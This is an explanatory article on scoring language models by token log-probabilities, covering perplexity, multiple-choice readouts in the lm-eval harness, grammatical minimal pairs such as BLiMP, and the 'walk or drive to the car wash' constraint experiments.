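# Token log-probabilities as evaluation signals for language models: what they measure and where they mislead

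## How a model's token probabilities become a score

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Chatbots write by repeatedly drawing from these probabilities. Researchers can instead choose a text themselves and compute the probability the model assigns to it. That probability, usually expressed as a logarithm, can serve as an evaluation score. If a model assigns a higher probability to "The keys are on the table" than to "The keys is on the table", that is some evidence that it has learned subject-verb agreement in English, and nobody has to grade a written answer. The same procedure works for factual questions and instructions, and many standard multiple-choice tests of language models use it.

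### From raw outputs to the probability of a text

Models read and predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding is the usual way to build that vocabulary. According to the slides of the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture, the algorithm starts with single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words therefore tend to become one token and rare words several.

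At each position in a text the network puts out one real number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and they sum to nothing in particular, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

In the textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Softmax converts the logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" into the probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The divisor is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. For example, "all" is 0.3 higher than "the" on both measures.

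The chain rule of probability extends this from one token to a whole text. Multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the context is "He went to the fridge for" and the continuation is "a cold beer". A model gives the continuation's three tokens the invented probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8.

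| Token | Probability, given all that came before | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| cold | 0.1 | −2.303 |
| beer | 0.8 | −0.223 |
| whole continuation | 0.04 (product) | −3.219 (sum) |

The string score is −3.219 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). About 70% of it comes from "cold", which the sum alone does not show. Dividing by three gives a mean of −1.073 per token. The exponential of the mean is the geometric mean of the three probabilities, 0.342. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare exam questions, ranks answers by this quantity. It does the computation in logarithms because a product of many small probabilities soon becomes numerically unstable. For five hundred tokens with probability 0.1 each, the product is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero, while the sum of the logarithms is −1,151.

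Perplexity is the exponential of the *negative* mean log-probability per token, so lower is better. Here it is exp(1.073) ≈ 2.92, about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely tokens at every step. Perplexity also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. If a second model split "beer" into two tokens and gave the continuation the same total of −3.219, its perplexity would be 2.24, even though it predicted the text no better. For comparisons across tokenizers, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes bits per byte, which converts the negative of the total from nats to bits and divides it by the length of the text in bytes. With its leading space, "a cold beer" is 12 bytes long, so both models score 0.39 bits per byte.

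The calculation requires a probability for "beer" after "a cold", even if the model would have generated "a glass of milk" on its own. The program gets this probability by supplying the earlier tokens itself, regardless of what the model would have preferred. This is called teacher forcing, a term that comes from training, where, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model always receives the correct history rather than its own guesses.

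The program can score the whole continuation by running the model once, because the usual left-to-right language model produces a prediction at every position of its input in a single pass. In the procedure Biderman and colleagues give, the program joins the context and the continuation, drops the last token because nothing after it needs predicting, and runs the model. It then applies softmax and the logarithm at the positions that predict the continuation, picks out the value for each actual token, and adds these values up. In the fridge example, the input ends at "cold", and the output at that position contains the probability of "beer".

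### From two log-probabilities to a preference

A score of −3.219 can be judged good or bad only by comparing it with another score, such as the log-probability of a rival continuation in the same context, because any particular sentence is improbable and longer ones are generally more so. The difference between the two log-probabilities is called the margin. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it is also the log-odds of one option against the other.

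If option A has a log-probability margin of +2 over option B, A is e² ≈ 7.39 times as probable as B. If only these two options count, the probability of A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) ≈ 0.88. This equals 1 / (1 + e⁻²), which is softmax applied to the two scores.

A score normalized over only the listed options doesn't show how much probability the model gave them in total. If a model gives A 0.74 and B 0.10, the log-probability margin is 2 and A's share of the two is 0.88. A model that gives them 0.074 and 0.010 has the same margin and share, although more than nine tenths of its probability is on other outputs. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "conditional answer probability", the right option's share of the probability on the listed options, from "answer probability", the right option's probability before this normalization.

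Accuracy is coarser than either. It records 1 if the right option scores highest and 0 otherwise, so the score stays at 0 while the right answer's probability climbs during training, until that answer overtakes the rest. Qian and colleagues compared evaluation setups on 26 two-billion-parameter models at successive stages of training, using 80 tasks in four languages. Raw answer probability gave the more useful signal for models of that size, while accuracy became competitive in three larger models.

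### Three readouts

A readout is the rule that turns token probabilities into a score, and three are in common use. The first, often called cloze scoring after the fill-in-the-blank test, scores the whole text of each possible answer. The second lists the answers in the prompt under letters and scores only the letters. The third compares the tokens for two possible replies to a question, typically "Yes" and "No". Other pairs also work. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, classify the sentiment of a sentence by comparing "positive" with "negative" as the next token. *Select a prompt-completion format*, in the documentation of the scoring library cappr, describes the same three readouts under other names.

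The program most people use is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, which Biderman and colleagues develop at the research group EleutherAI. All three readouts pass through the same steps in it:

1. A configuration file tells the harness how to build the context from a test item (`doc_to_text`), which strings are the candidate answers (`doc_to_choice`) and which of them is correct (`doc_to_target`).
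2. Because the task has the output type `multiple_choice`, the harness makes one request per candidate, a pair of context and continuation.
3. The function `loglikelihood()` tokenizes each pair, runs the teacher-forced pass and returns the summed log-probability. It also returns a flag for whether greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, would have produced that exact string.
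4. The metric `acc` takes the candidate with the highest sum, compares it with the stored answer and records 1 or 0. The harness then averages over items.

The three readouts differ in their input text. The harness's *Prompt Formats* page has ready-made layouts for two of them. Its guide *Your First Task* has a complete configuration for the third, which uses BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages.

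| Readout | Context | Strings scored | Setting in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole continuation | the question, then "Answer:" | "Berlin", "Madrid", "Paris", "London" | `formats: cloze` |
| Option label | the question, the four cities as A to D, then "Answer:" | "A", "B", "C", "D" | `formats: mcqa` |
| Yes/No token | a passage, a question about it, then "Answer:" | "no", "yes" | `doc_to_choice: ["no", "yes"]` |

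Scoring whole continuations requires corrections because they differ in length and in how common their words are. But the input never contains the rival answers, so their order cannot affect the result, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out. Scoring only the answer labels avoids the differences in length, which is the reason *PalmX 2025* (2025) gives for using labels in its test of Arabic and Islamic culture. It also takes little compute, because one pass yields the probabilities of all four letters. However, the model then has to connect a letter with an answer.

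A Yes/No readout also takes little compute, but its score depends on which spellings of the labels are counted. "Yes", "yes" and "YES" are different tokens, as are the versions with and without a leading space, and the BoolQ configuration counts only the lower-case words. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which scores statements about images as true or false, adds up the probabilities of several spellings of each label before taking the log-odds.

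The choice between cloze scoring and option labels can change what a researcher concludes about a model. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, a model from 2022, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that nearly all have four options. It got 72.4% right with cloze scoring and 26.5% with option labels, which is roughly what guessing would give. The model's completions suggested that it had failed to follow the lettered format, and Biderman and colleagues remark that if labels had been the convention at the time, developers might have thrown out good training data. Mistral-7B, a stronger model, did better with labels on the harder half of the same benchmark, scoring 72.4% compared with 50.1% with cloze. Qian and colleagues find that cloze works better for small models and that labels catch up in larger ones. A low score with option labels can therefore mean either that the model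 doesn't know the answer or that it can't use the lettered format.

A high score under that readout could in principle come from a preference for certain letters. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) reports a relevant test, in which the letters changed places while the answers stayed where they were. Across 43,182 paired choices, 18 models kept the same answer in 57% and the same letter in 19%. The label readout was therefore mostly following something other than the letter, but that could have been the answer's position in the list.

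How well a model can handle answer letters depends a good deal on its training. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A post-trained model is then trained further, usually on instructions paired with good responses and then on preferences between alternative responses.

NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* recommends the method especially for base models because it requires no instruction-following or particular output format. This advice is right for cloze scoring, but the ARC-Easy result for GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model, shows that it needs qualification when the model scores labels.

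### Where people come in

The method is "human-free" in the sense that no person reads anything during scoring. The harness compares a few numbers and checks the result against the stored answer, without using a second model as a judge.

It works because somebody fixed the set of answers beforehand. Biderman and colleagues describe what they call the Key Problem: one idea can be put into words in many ways, and the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same are the very models under evaluation. With free-form answers an evaluator has to pay human graders or trust a model to grade. With four fixed strings the problem does not arise. (The evaluator does need access to the probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics, scored open-weight models by log-probability but had to let closed ones write out their answers.)

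Before any scoring, people write the question and the wrong answers, which have to be tempting. They also word the prompt, and for most tasks in NorEval, the Norwegian benchmark in the study by Qian and colleagues, they wrote four to six versions of it. They choose the readout, which has effects as large as those described above, and they decide which continuation is right. The BoolQ configuration stores that decision as a single number, 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". If the label is wrong, or if the passage supports either reply, the harness will mark a sensible preference as an error, whichever model is being tested.

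## Comparing two continuations: what a minimal pair isolates

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ to the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" and about 2⁻⁵⁵ to the grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" (slides by Futrell, 2026). The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable, likely because "snails", "died" and "old" are more common words than "crustaceans" and "expired". Probability also depends on a string's length and plausibility, so we can't tell from one string's probability whether it is grammatical.

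The mismatch with human judgment can be much larger. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) replaced words in natural sentences to find strings on which two models disagreed. GPT-2 gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a log-probability of −40.45, higher than the −64.92 it gave "You can reach his stories on an instant". All ten people who saw this pair thought the second sentence was more likely to turn up in speech or writing. The researchers were searching for failures, so a gap this large is not typical.

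Futrell also compares two sentences that are more alike. "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" is about 3.25 times as probable as "The key to the cabinets are rusty", a margin of 1.18 nats in favour of the grammatical sentence. The two share nearly all their words, so most of the factors that raise or lower the probability of one do the same to the other. Linguists call two texts that differ only in the feature under test a minimal pair. Researchers had long justified using such pairs informally, on the ground that everything else is equal, but specifying what "everything else" includes takes some work.

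### How the message cancels

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, start from how a text comes to be written. Somebody has a message to convey, and then puts it into words, usually according to the grammar and occasionally with a mistake. The probability of a string *s* adds up all the ways it could have arisen:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

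The sum runs over every message *m* and both values of *g*, which is 1 if the message is expressed grammatically and 0 if it isn't. P(*m*) is the probability that someone would want to convey *m*. Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording, to keep the mathematics manageable, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages.

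The account also needs a model of mistakes. Let ε be the probability of an error, and let there be K different errors that a writer could make at any point, all equally likely. One particular error then has probability ε/K. Take a grammatical string *s* that expresses the message *m*, and a string *s′* that differs from it by one error and that a reader would take as a botched attempt at the same message:

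P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) · P(m)

P(s′) ≈ (1 − ε) · (ε/K) · P(m)

The margin is then

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ log(K/ε)

P(m) cancels because it lowers both strings' log-probabilities by the same amount, so the margin doesn't depend on how common the message is. With an error rate ε of 0.01 and K = 100 possible errors (invented figures), K/ε is 10,000 and the margin is about 9.2 nats. A second error in the same string would add another 9.2 nats.

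The approximation ignores the chance that a correct sentence was produced by mistake in place of another, which is small as long as errors are rare. It also assumes that the error rate is roughly the same for every message. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail for some sentences, such as those with several nested clauses, where people make more mistakes.

Some errors are also more common than others. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* that people often make errors like "The key to the cabinets are" because a plural noun comes right before the verb. Human-written training text will therefore contain many such errors, which may be part of why Futrell's margin is 1.18 nats, far below 9.2. A small margin can mean that people often break the rule, so it does not by itself show that a model has learned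 the rule badly.

### When the message does not cancel

Suppose now that the two strings point to different messages, *m₁* for the grammatical string and *m₂* for the ungrammatical one. The margin becomes

log P(m₁) − log P(m₂) + log(K/ε)

If *m₂* is 100,000 times as probable as *m₁*, the message terms contribute −11.5 nats and the error term still contributes +9.2. The margin is −2.3, which makes the ungrammatical string ten times as probable as the grammatical one, even though the penalty for the error has not changed.

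Hu and colleagues illustrate the reversal with "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". Only the first sentence is grammatical, but "he" is far more common in text than "Cordelia", so a model may well give the second sentence the higher probability. The pair is therefore a poor test of whether a model knows the rule for "herself". A fairer test would compare "He went to the store herself" with "He went to the store himself".

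Differences in how probable two messages are can be hard to spot when the strings differ by a single letter. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". Hu and colleagues explain that on Earth a message about one moon is much more probable than a message about several. "The moon emerge" is one error away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges", and most of its probability comes from "The moon emerges".

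This example doesn't fit their own definition well. They require the ungrammatical member of a minimal pair to be a likely botching of the *same* message as the grammatical member, which "The moon emerge" is not when paired with "The moons emerge". Yet they count the minimal pairs in this small set of strings by number of edits, and this pair is among their seven. The derivation needs the stricter requirement. By that standard even Futrell's cabinets example is questionable, because "The key to the cabinets are rusty" could be a slip for a sentence about one key.

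### BLiMP, the standard test

Most work on English grammar uses *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher log-probability.

| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
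| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? |

Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a script filled the templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The script sometimes produces odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does no harm because both members of the pair are equally odd. The derivation above supports their argument, since the probability of the message cancels whether it is high or low.

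However, it cancels better in some rows of the table than in others. "Disgust" and "disgusts" carry the same content, but "disturbing" and "boasting" are different verbs, and a model may favour one of them for reasons unrelated to which verbs take an object. A later section covers corrections for word frequency. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) object in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that the templates often yield sentences with little structural variety. Subtraction doesn't fix this, because a thousand sentences built on one pattern still test the rule in only a narrow range of settings.

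To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each set. The majority judgment matched the benchmark's label on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual judgments matched it 88.6% of the time. In 2019, GPT-2 scored 81.5% on the benchmark, while a model based only on counts of sequences of up to five words scored 61.2%.

Scores have not obviously changed much since. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) reports scores between 74% and 80% for six models. GPT-2 scored highest, and Qwen3.5-9B, a far larger and newer model, scored one point lower. The experiment passes the models' internal activity through an additional network, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat. Even so, a high BLiMP score clearly does not measure a model's general capability.

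### Testing the account

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese from BLiMP and several similar collections. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English and two smaller models for Chinese.

If a string's probability depends largely on its message, the scores of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated across pairs. If probability reflected only grammaticality, all ungrammatical strings would have probabilities near zero. Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation in every dataset and with every model. It was weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning, as measured by the distance between a separate model's numerical representations of the two sentences.

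This must hold if the account is right, but it is a weak test, because two sentences that differ in only one word will have similar scores on almost any theory of what makes text probable. Pairs that are further apart in meaning presumably also share fewer words, so the difference in wording could also explain the weakening.

Human ratings provide a stronger test of the account. According to the account, the margin within a pair reflects how serious the error is, and so should the difference between people's ratings of the two sentences. Hu and colleagues used 1,883 English pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. Native speakers had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale.

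The two sentences in some of these pairs have little wording in common. One pairs a sentence about apples that "fell just a short fall to the lower deck" with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues therefore dropped the quarter of the pairs whose wording differed most. Among the remaining pairs, larger margins went with larger differences in human ratings, in both languages.

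The match should also get worse as the two sentences diverge in meaning, because the messages then no longer cancel. This happened in English but did not show clearly in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in how far apart they were, that the model measuring their distance may have been poor, or that Chinese speakers' ratings reflect somewhat different things. There are too few pairs to tell which explanation is right, and the evidence for this prediction about meaning so far comes from one English dataset.

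The remaining prediction is that the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences will overlap heavily when the sentences are not paired. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this overlap. It equals the probability that a random grammatical sentence outscores a random ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Across five ways of scoring, some of them corrected for length or word frequency, AUC never exceeded 0.75, whereas the same models were right about 80% of the time on the paired comparison.

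Those two figures are closer than the words "poor" and "high" suggest, partly because 0.75 is the best of several scores. A Dutch version of BLiMP gives a cleaner contrast. Wang and colleagues scored its sentences with Gemma-2-9B, using the mean log-probability per token. Grammatical sentences scored higher than their own ungrammatical partners 86% of the time, but higher than ungrammatical sentences drawn from anywhere in the benchmark 63% of the time. The sentences, model and scoring method are the same in both comparisons, so the drop comes entirely from breaking up the pairs.

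### The objection that people need no pairs

Some critics think this overlap disqualifies the method. In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) point out that a person can judge whether a single sentence is well formed. If probability reflected a model's knowledge of grammar, they argue, some threshold should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. They looked for the best possible threshold in 13 models, on BLiMP and another set of sentences, but even that threshold classified only 55% to 61% of the sentences correctly. They consider it a double standard to give models a comparison that people don't need.

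Hu and colleagues reply that the overlap follows from their account, whether or not a model has learned the grammar. For raw probability there is even a simple argument that no threshold can work. Grammatical sentences have no maximum length, so there are infinitely many of them, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Only finitely many can therefore be more probable than any given ungrammatical string. All the rest fall below it. Hu and colleagues add that a fair test has to suit what is being tested, and a language model's training is for predicting text, with no step that asks for verdicts on sentences. (Asking a model for such verdicts in words is a different method, with problems of its own.)

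This seems right as a defence of the minimal pair, but it does not make the overlap evidence for grammatical knowledge, since the account predicts overlap whether or not the model has that knowledge. Leivada and colleagues are also correct that, given one unfamiliar sentence and no partner, we can't tell from its probability alone whether it is grammatical. That limitation is acceptable for someone writing test pairs, but not for someone checking a student's essay.

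Work on models' internal activations suggests that the model itself does represent the distinction. Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these activations, on 50,000 ordinary English sentences and copies of them with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. Without any Dutch training data, the probe raised AUC for Gemma-2-9B from 0.63 to 0.73 on the unpaired Dutch sentences. On the Dutch pairs, it did slightly worse than log-probability (84% against 86%).

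A probe might only have learned how probable each sentence is. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested this in 25 models by fitting probes to deliberately misleading examples, in which the grammatical sentences were improbable and the ungrammatical ones probable. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. A model's activations therefore carry information about whether a single sentence is grammatical, and the sentence's probability is a poor measure of it. Unlike the margin, the probes needed labelled examples to find that information.

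The same critics later challenged the pairs themselves. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) took 50 sentences like "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending in four ways. "Cold beer" is merely less frequent, while "water cold" is ungrammatical. "Cold tears" and "cold laptops" are both grammatical, but the first is a strange thing to want and the second makes no sense as a drink. If low probability were a mark of bad grammar, "water cold" should have stood out from the other endings, but it did not.

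In seven of the eight models, the drop in log-probability did not differ significantly between the strange endings and the ungrammatical ones. In the eighth, the strange endings caused the larger drop. The nonsensical endings caused a significantly larger drop than bad word order in all eight. Leivada and colleagues compare inferring bad grammar from low probability to judging how salty a dish is by the diner's face, since too much oregano may produce the same grimace.

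This result is consistent with the account of Hu and colleagues. "Cold tears" is a correct wording of a very improbable message, and their derivation does not require an improbable message to lower the log-probability less than an error does. But the experiment shows how much the interpretation depends on whoever built the pair. A margin of 9 nats looks the same whether it comes from word order or from the mention of laptops. The margin measures the effect of whatever differs between the strings, so a researcher can attribute it to a rule of grammar only after making sure that nothing else differs.

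Isolating a single difference is harder when a minimal pair tests knowledge of the world, because the two sentences have to differ in meaning. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared sentences describing impossible events with sentences describing unlikely ones. Under certain conditions, every model they tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance. For example, the models assigned a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence ending in "by the explorer". A brake can't issue parking tickets, but it is more closely related to cars than an explorer is. Changing that one word therefore changes both whether the event is possible and how closely the last word is related to the rest of the sentence.

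### The margin as an experimental outcome

So far the text has changed while the model stayed the same. Researchers can also keep the pair fixed and alter the model, then see what happens to the margin. Hardy and Padó did this to find out whether language models contain dedicated detectors for grammatical violations. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activity down into a large number of separate features, only a few of them active at a time. The experiment had three steps:

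1. Find the features that are more active on the ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP than on their grammatical partners.
2. Ablate these features, that is, set them to zero, and compute the log-probabilities of both sentences again.
3. Repeat the ablation with an equal number of randomly chosen features for comparison.

If the features are violation detectors, switching them off should make ungrammatical sentences more probable without affecting grammatical ones, so the margin should shrink. The pair is useful here because an ablation that shifts the log-probability of all text by the same amount doesn't change the margin.

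In GPT-2, ablating 15 such features raised the average log-probability of sentences with subject-verb agreement errors by 0.26 nats and that of the correct sentences by 0.23, so the margin between them shrank by only 0.03. For quantifiers, the increases were 0.44 and 0.13, which shrank the margin by 0.31. Even there, the log-probability of the correct sentences rose more than it would have if the features detected only errors.

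Hardy and Padó required a real detector to pass three tests: a larger rise for ungrammatical sentences than random ablation produces, almost no change for grammatical sentences, and a stronger effect on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones. Of 13 phenomena tested in six models, only one, in GPT-2, passed all three with statistical significance. This does not rule out such detectors, because they may be spread over several layers, or the autoencoders may have failed to separate them from other features. In two of the Gemma models, all 13 phenomena passed the test that uses only the ungrammatical sentences, so without the grammatical partners, those models would have seemed to have a violation detector for every phenomenon.

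## Comparing two contexts: how far a constraint moves the answer

In February 2026 a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Suppose a model's log-probability margin for "walk" over "drive" on this question is +2. The need to bring the car may have had no effect on the margin, or it may have lowered it from a much higher value. To find out which, we need the margin on a similar question in which nobody needs the car.

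So the two answers now stay fixed while the context changes. Write s(x) for the margin in context x:

s(x) = log P(walk | x) − log P(drive | x)

The constraint effect is the difference that the constraint makes to this margin:

constraint effect = s(constraint present) − s(constraint absent)

If the same invented model has a margin of +6 for a trip to a coffee shop, its constraint effect is 2 − 6 = −4 nats. The need for the car divides the odds of walking by e⁴ ≈ 55, but the model still answers "walk".

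Each margin already cancels whatever affects both answers equally. Subtracting one context's margin from the other's also cancels any bias towards one answer that is the same in both contexts. For example, "walk" may be the more common word in this position, or the training data may have contained a lot of advice to get more exercise. If such a bias adds 1.5 nats to both margins, it doesn't change the constraint effect.

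The constraint effect also equals the change in log P(walk) minus the change in log P(drive), which is the same four log-probabilities grouped by answer. Any side effect of the edit that changes one answer's log-probability more than the other's therefore remains in the constraint effect, even if it is unrelated to the constraint.

### Repeated words

One such side effect is contextual entrainment. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a word becomes a more probable answer simply because it occurs earlier in the prompt. They asked, for example, what colour mangoes are on the inside, and put a statement about bananas, a statement about Ottawa or a single random word such as "Promotion" in front of the question. In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, the repeated word typically started at a probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and could become 10 to 100 times as probable.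 That is 2.3 to 4.6 nats, as large as many of the constraint effects reported below. (A word that already has a probability of 0.5 obviously can't rise tenfold.)

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured the same thing for whole sentences. Putting a statement before a factual question raised that statement's log-probability as a reply by an average of 2.02 nats per token across six models, or about 12 nats for a six-token sentence. The gain was between 1.48 and 2.32 nats per token in the three instruction-tuned models, so post-training did not remove the effect. The effect was only slightly smaller in larger models: on opinion questions, the gain fell from 3.91 nats per token in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the largest.

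Suppose a researcher adds the constraint "You can't drive, the road is closed". Its meaning should make "drive" less probable, but repeating the word makes it more probable, and the constraint effect is the sum of the two. This problem is clearest in instructions that forbid a word. Researchers usually correct for it by making both answers occur equally often in both contexts, or by adding a third context with an irrelevant clause of the same structure.

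The car-wash question does well by this standard, since every version mentions both walking and driving and none states the constraint. But the word "car" occurs in only one of the two contexts, and it is associated with "drive". The same kind of association led models to prefer a parking ticket issued by a brake.

### The car-wash sweeps

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the margin in seven open-weight models: four sizes of Qwen3, Qwen3.5-27B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They scored each question in two steps:

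1. Put the question into the model's chat format and append a fixed anchor, a new line with the word "Final:", at the point where the reply begins.
2. Compute the margin of WALK over DRIVE after the anchor, adding up the probabilities of each word's spelling variants.

The anchor keeps a chat model from beginning with something like "Great question", which would make both answer words improbable. It also makes the model commit to an answer before writing any reasoning. Since the procedure generates no text, the results vary only with the wording of the question, and Li and colleagues used six phrasings.

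With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models preferred WALK on all six phrasings, with mean margins from +2.2 to +13.8. GPT-OSS-120B preferred DRIVE on all six, with a mean of −2.4. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a petrol station 50 metres away, and with a flat tyre and a tyre shop 80 metres away. Over all three scenarios, the six failing models got 9 of 108 prompts right and GPT-OSS-120B got 16 of 18. The tyre question is a doubtful replication because Li and colleagues count DRIVE as correct, but elsewhere in the paper they give driving on a flat tyre as an example of a violated precondition.

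The more informative experiment varied the distance. Li and colleagues put the car wash at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, and did the same with a coffee shop. For the coffee shop the sensible answer changes from walking to driving as the distance grows. For the car wash it is always driving. They set out two possibilities:

- The constraint gates the decision. The car-wash margin is then negative at every distance and the curve is flat, whatever the coffee-shop curve does.
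- The constraint is one input among others. The car-wash curve then has the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but lies lower by some amount δ.

The curves fitted the second description. For the car wash, the two curves had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.97, depending on the model, and an average shift of −2.0 to −10.1 nats. In the six failing models, the car-wash curve crossed over to DRIVE between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint shifts the decision but does not determine it.

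The evidence against a gate is strong. If the need for the car determined the answer, no model would prefer walking at 10 metres and driving at 5 kilometres. The claim that the shift is roughly constant is weaker, because the correlation between the curves would be 1 even if the car-wash curve were half as steep as the other. In Qwen3-8B, the gap between the curves is 8.8 nats at 10 metres but averages 4.9, so it must be narrower at some greater distances. The constraint flattens that model's curve somewhat as well as lowering it.

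The constraint may also not account for the whole shift, since the coffee-shop questions differ from the car-wash questions in more than the need for a car. Li and colleagues ran an occlusion test that bears on this, though they used it for a different purpose. An occlusion test measures how far the score moves when one phrase of the input is replaced. They replaced either the goal or the distance, in three ways.

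| Replacement | For the goal, "get my car washed" | For the distance, "just 100m away from my home" |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | a blank | a blank |
| Neutral | "take care of something" | "not far from my home" |
| Contradicting | "buy a coffee" | "100km away from my home" |

Replacing the distance moved every model towards DRIVE. Replacing the goal generally had smaller effects, and their direction was inconsistent. The ratio between the two effects depended heavily on the replacement. In Qwen3-8B, the distance had 7.6 times the effect of the goal with neutral phrases and 38.2 times with contradicting ones. In GPT-OSS-120B, the distance had 4.5 times the effect of the goal with blanks, but only half the effect with neutral phrases. Some replacements change the prompt more than others. "Not far from my home" is still close by, while 100 kilometres is a thousand times the original distance. Li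 and colleagues therefore treat the test only as a rough ranking and base their conclusions on the sweeps.

The contradicting goal changes "get my car washed" to "buy a coffee", which removes the constraint and leaves the rest of the question as it was. This makes it a closer comparison than the coffee-shop questions. In Qwen3-14B, the contradicting distance had 32.7 times the effect of this edit. If the edit had moved the margin by the 7.1 nats that the sweep gives for the same model, the distance would have had to move it by more than 230 nats. That can't be right, because the model's margins at 10 metres are below 18. The edit must have had a much smaller effect, and a good part of the 7.1 nats probably reflects other differences in wording. But a question about buying coffee at a car wash is odd, and may itself be a poor baseline.

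Li and colleagues ran four further sweeps on six of the models. One varied the price at a cheaper shop that doesn't offer the service in question, and another varied how far someone has to carry a heavy purchase. The constrained and unconstrained curves again had similar shapes, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.94, but this time the shifts were large enough for most models to choose correctly at every value. A model can therefore answer a series of such questions correctly without the constraint acting as a gate. The other two sweeps were uninformative because their control curves never crossed from one answer to the other.

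### Why the more sensitive model can be wrong

A model's answer depends on its final margin, but the constraint effect measures only how far the margin moved. The table compares the invented model from the start of this section with three real ones, all at a distance of 10 metres.

| Model | Coffee-shop margin | Car-wash margin | Constraint effect | Answer at the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | +6.0 | +2.0 | −4.0 | walk |
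| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −13.9 | walk |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −1.9 | walk |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.0 | drive |

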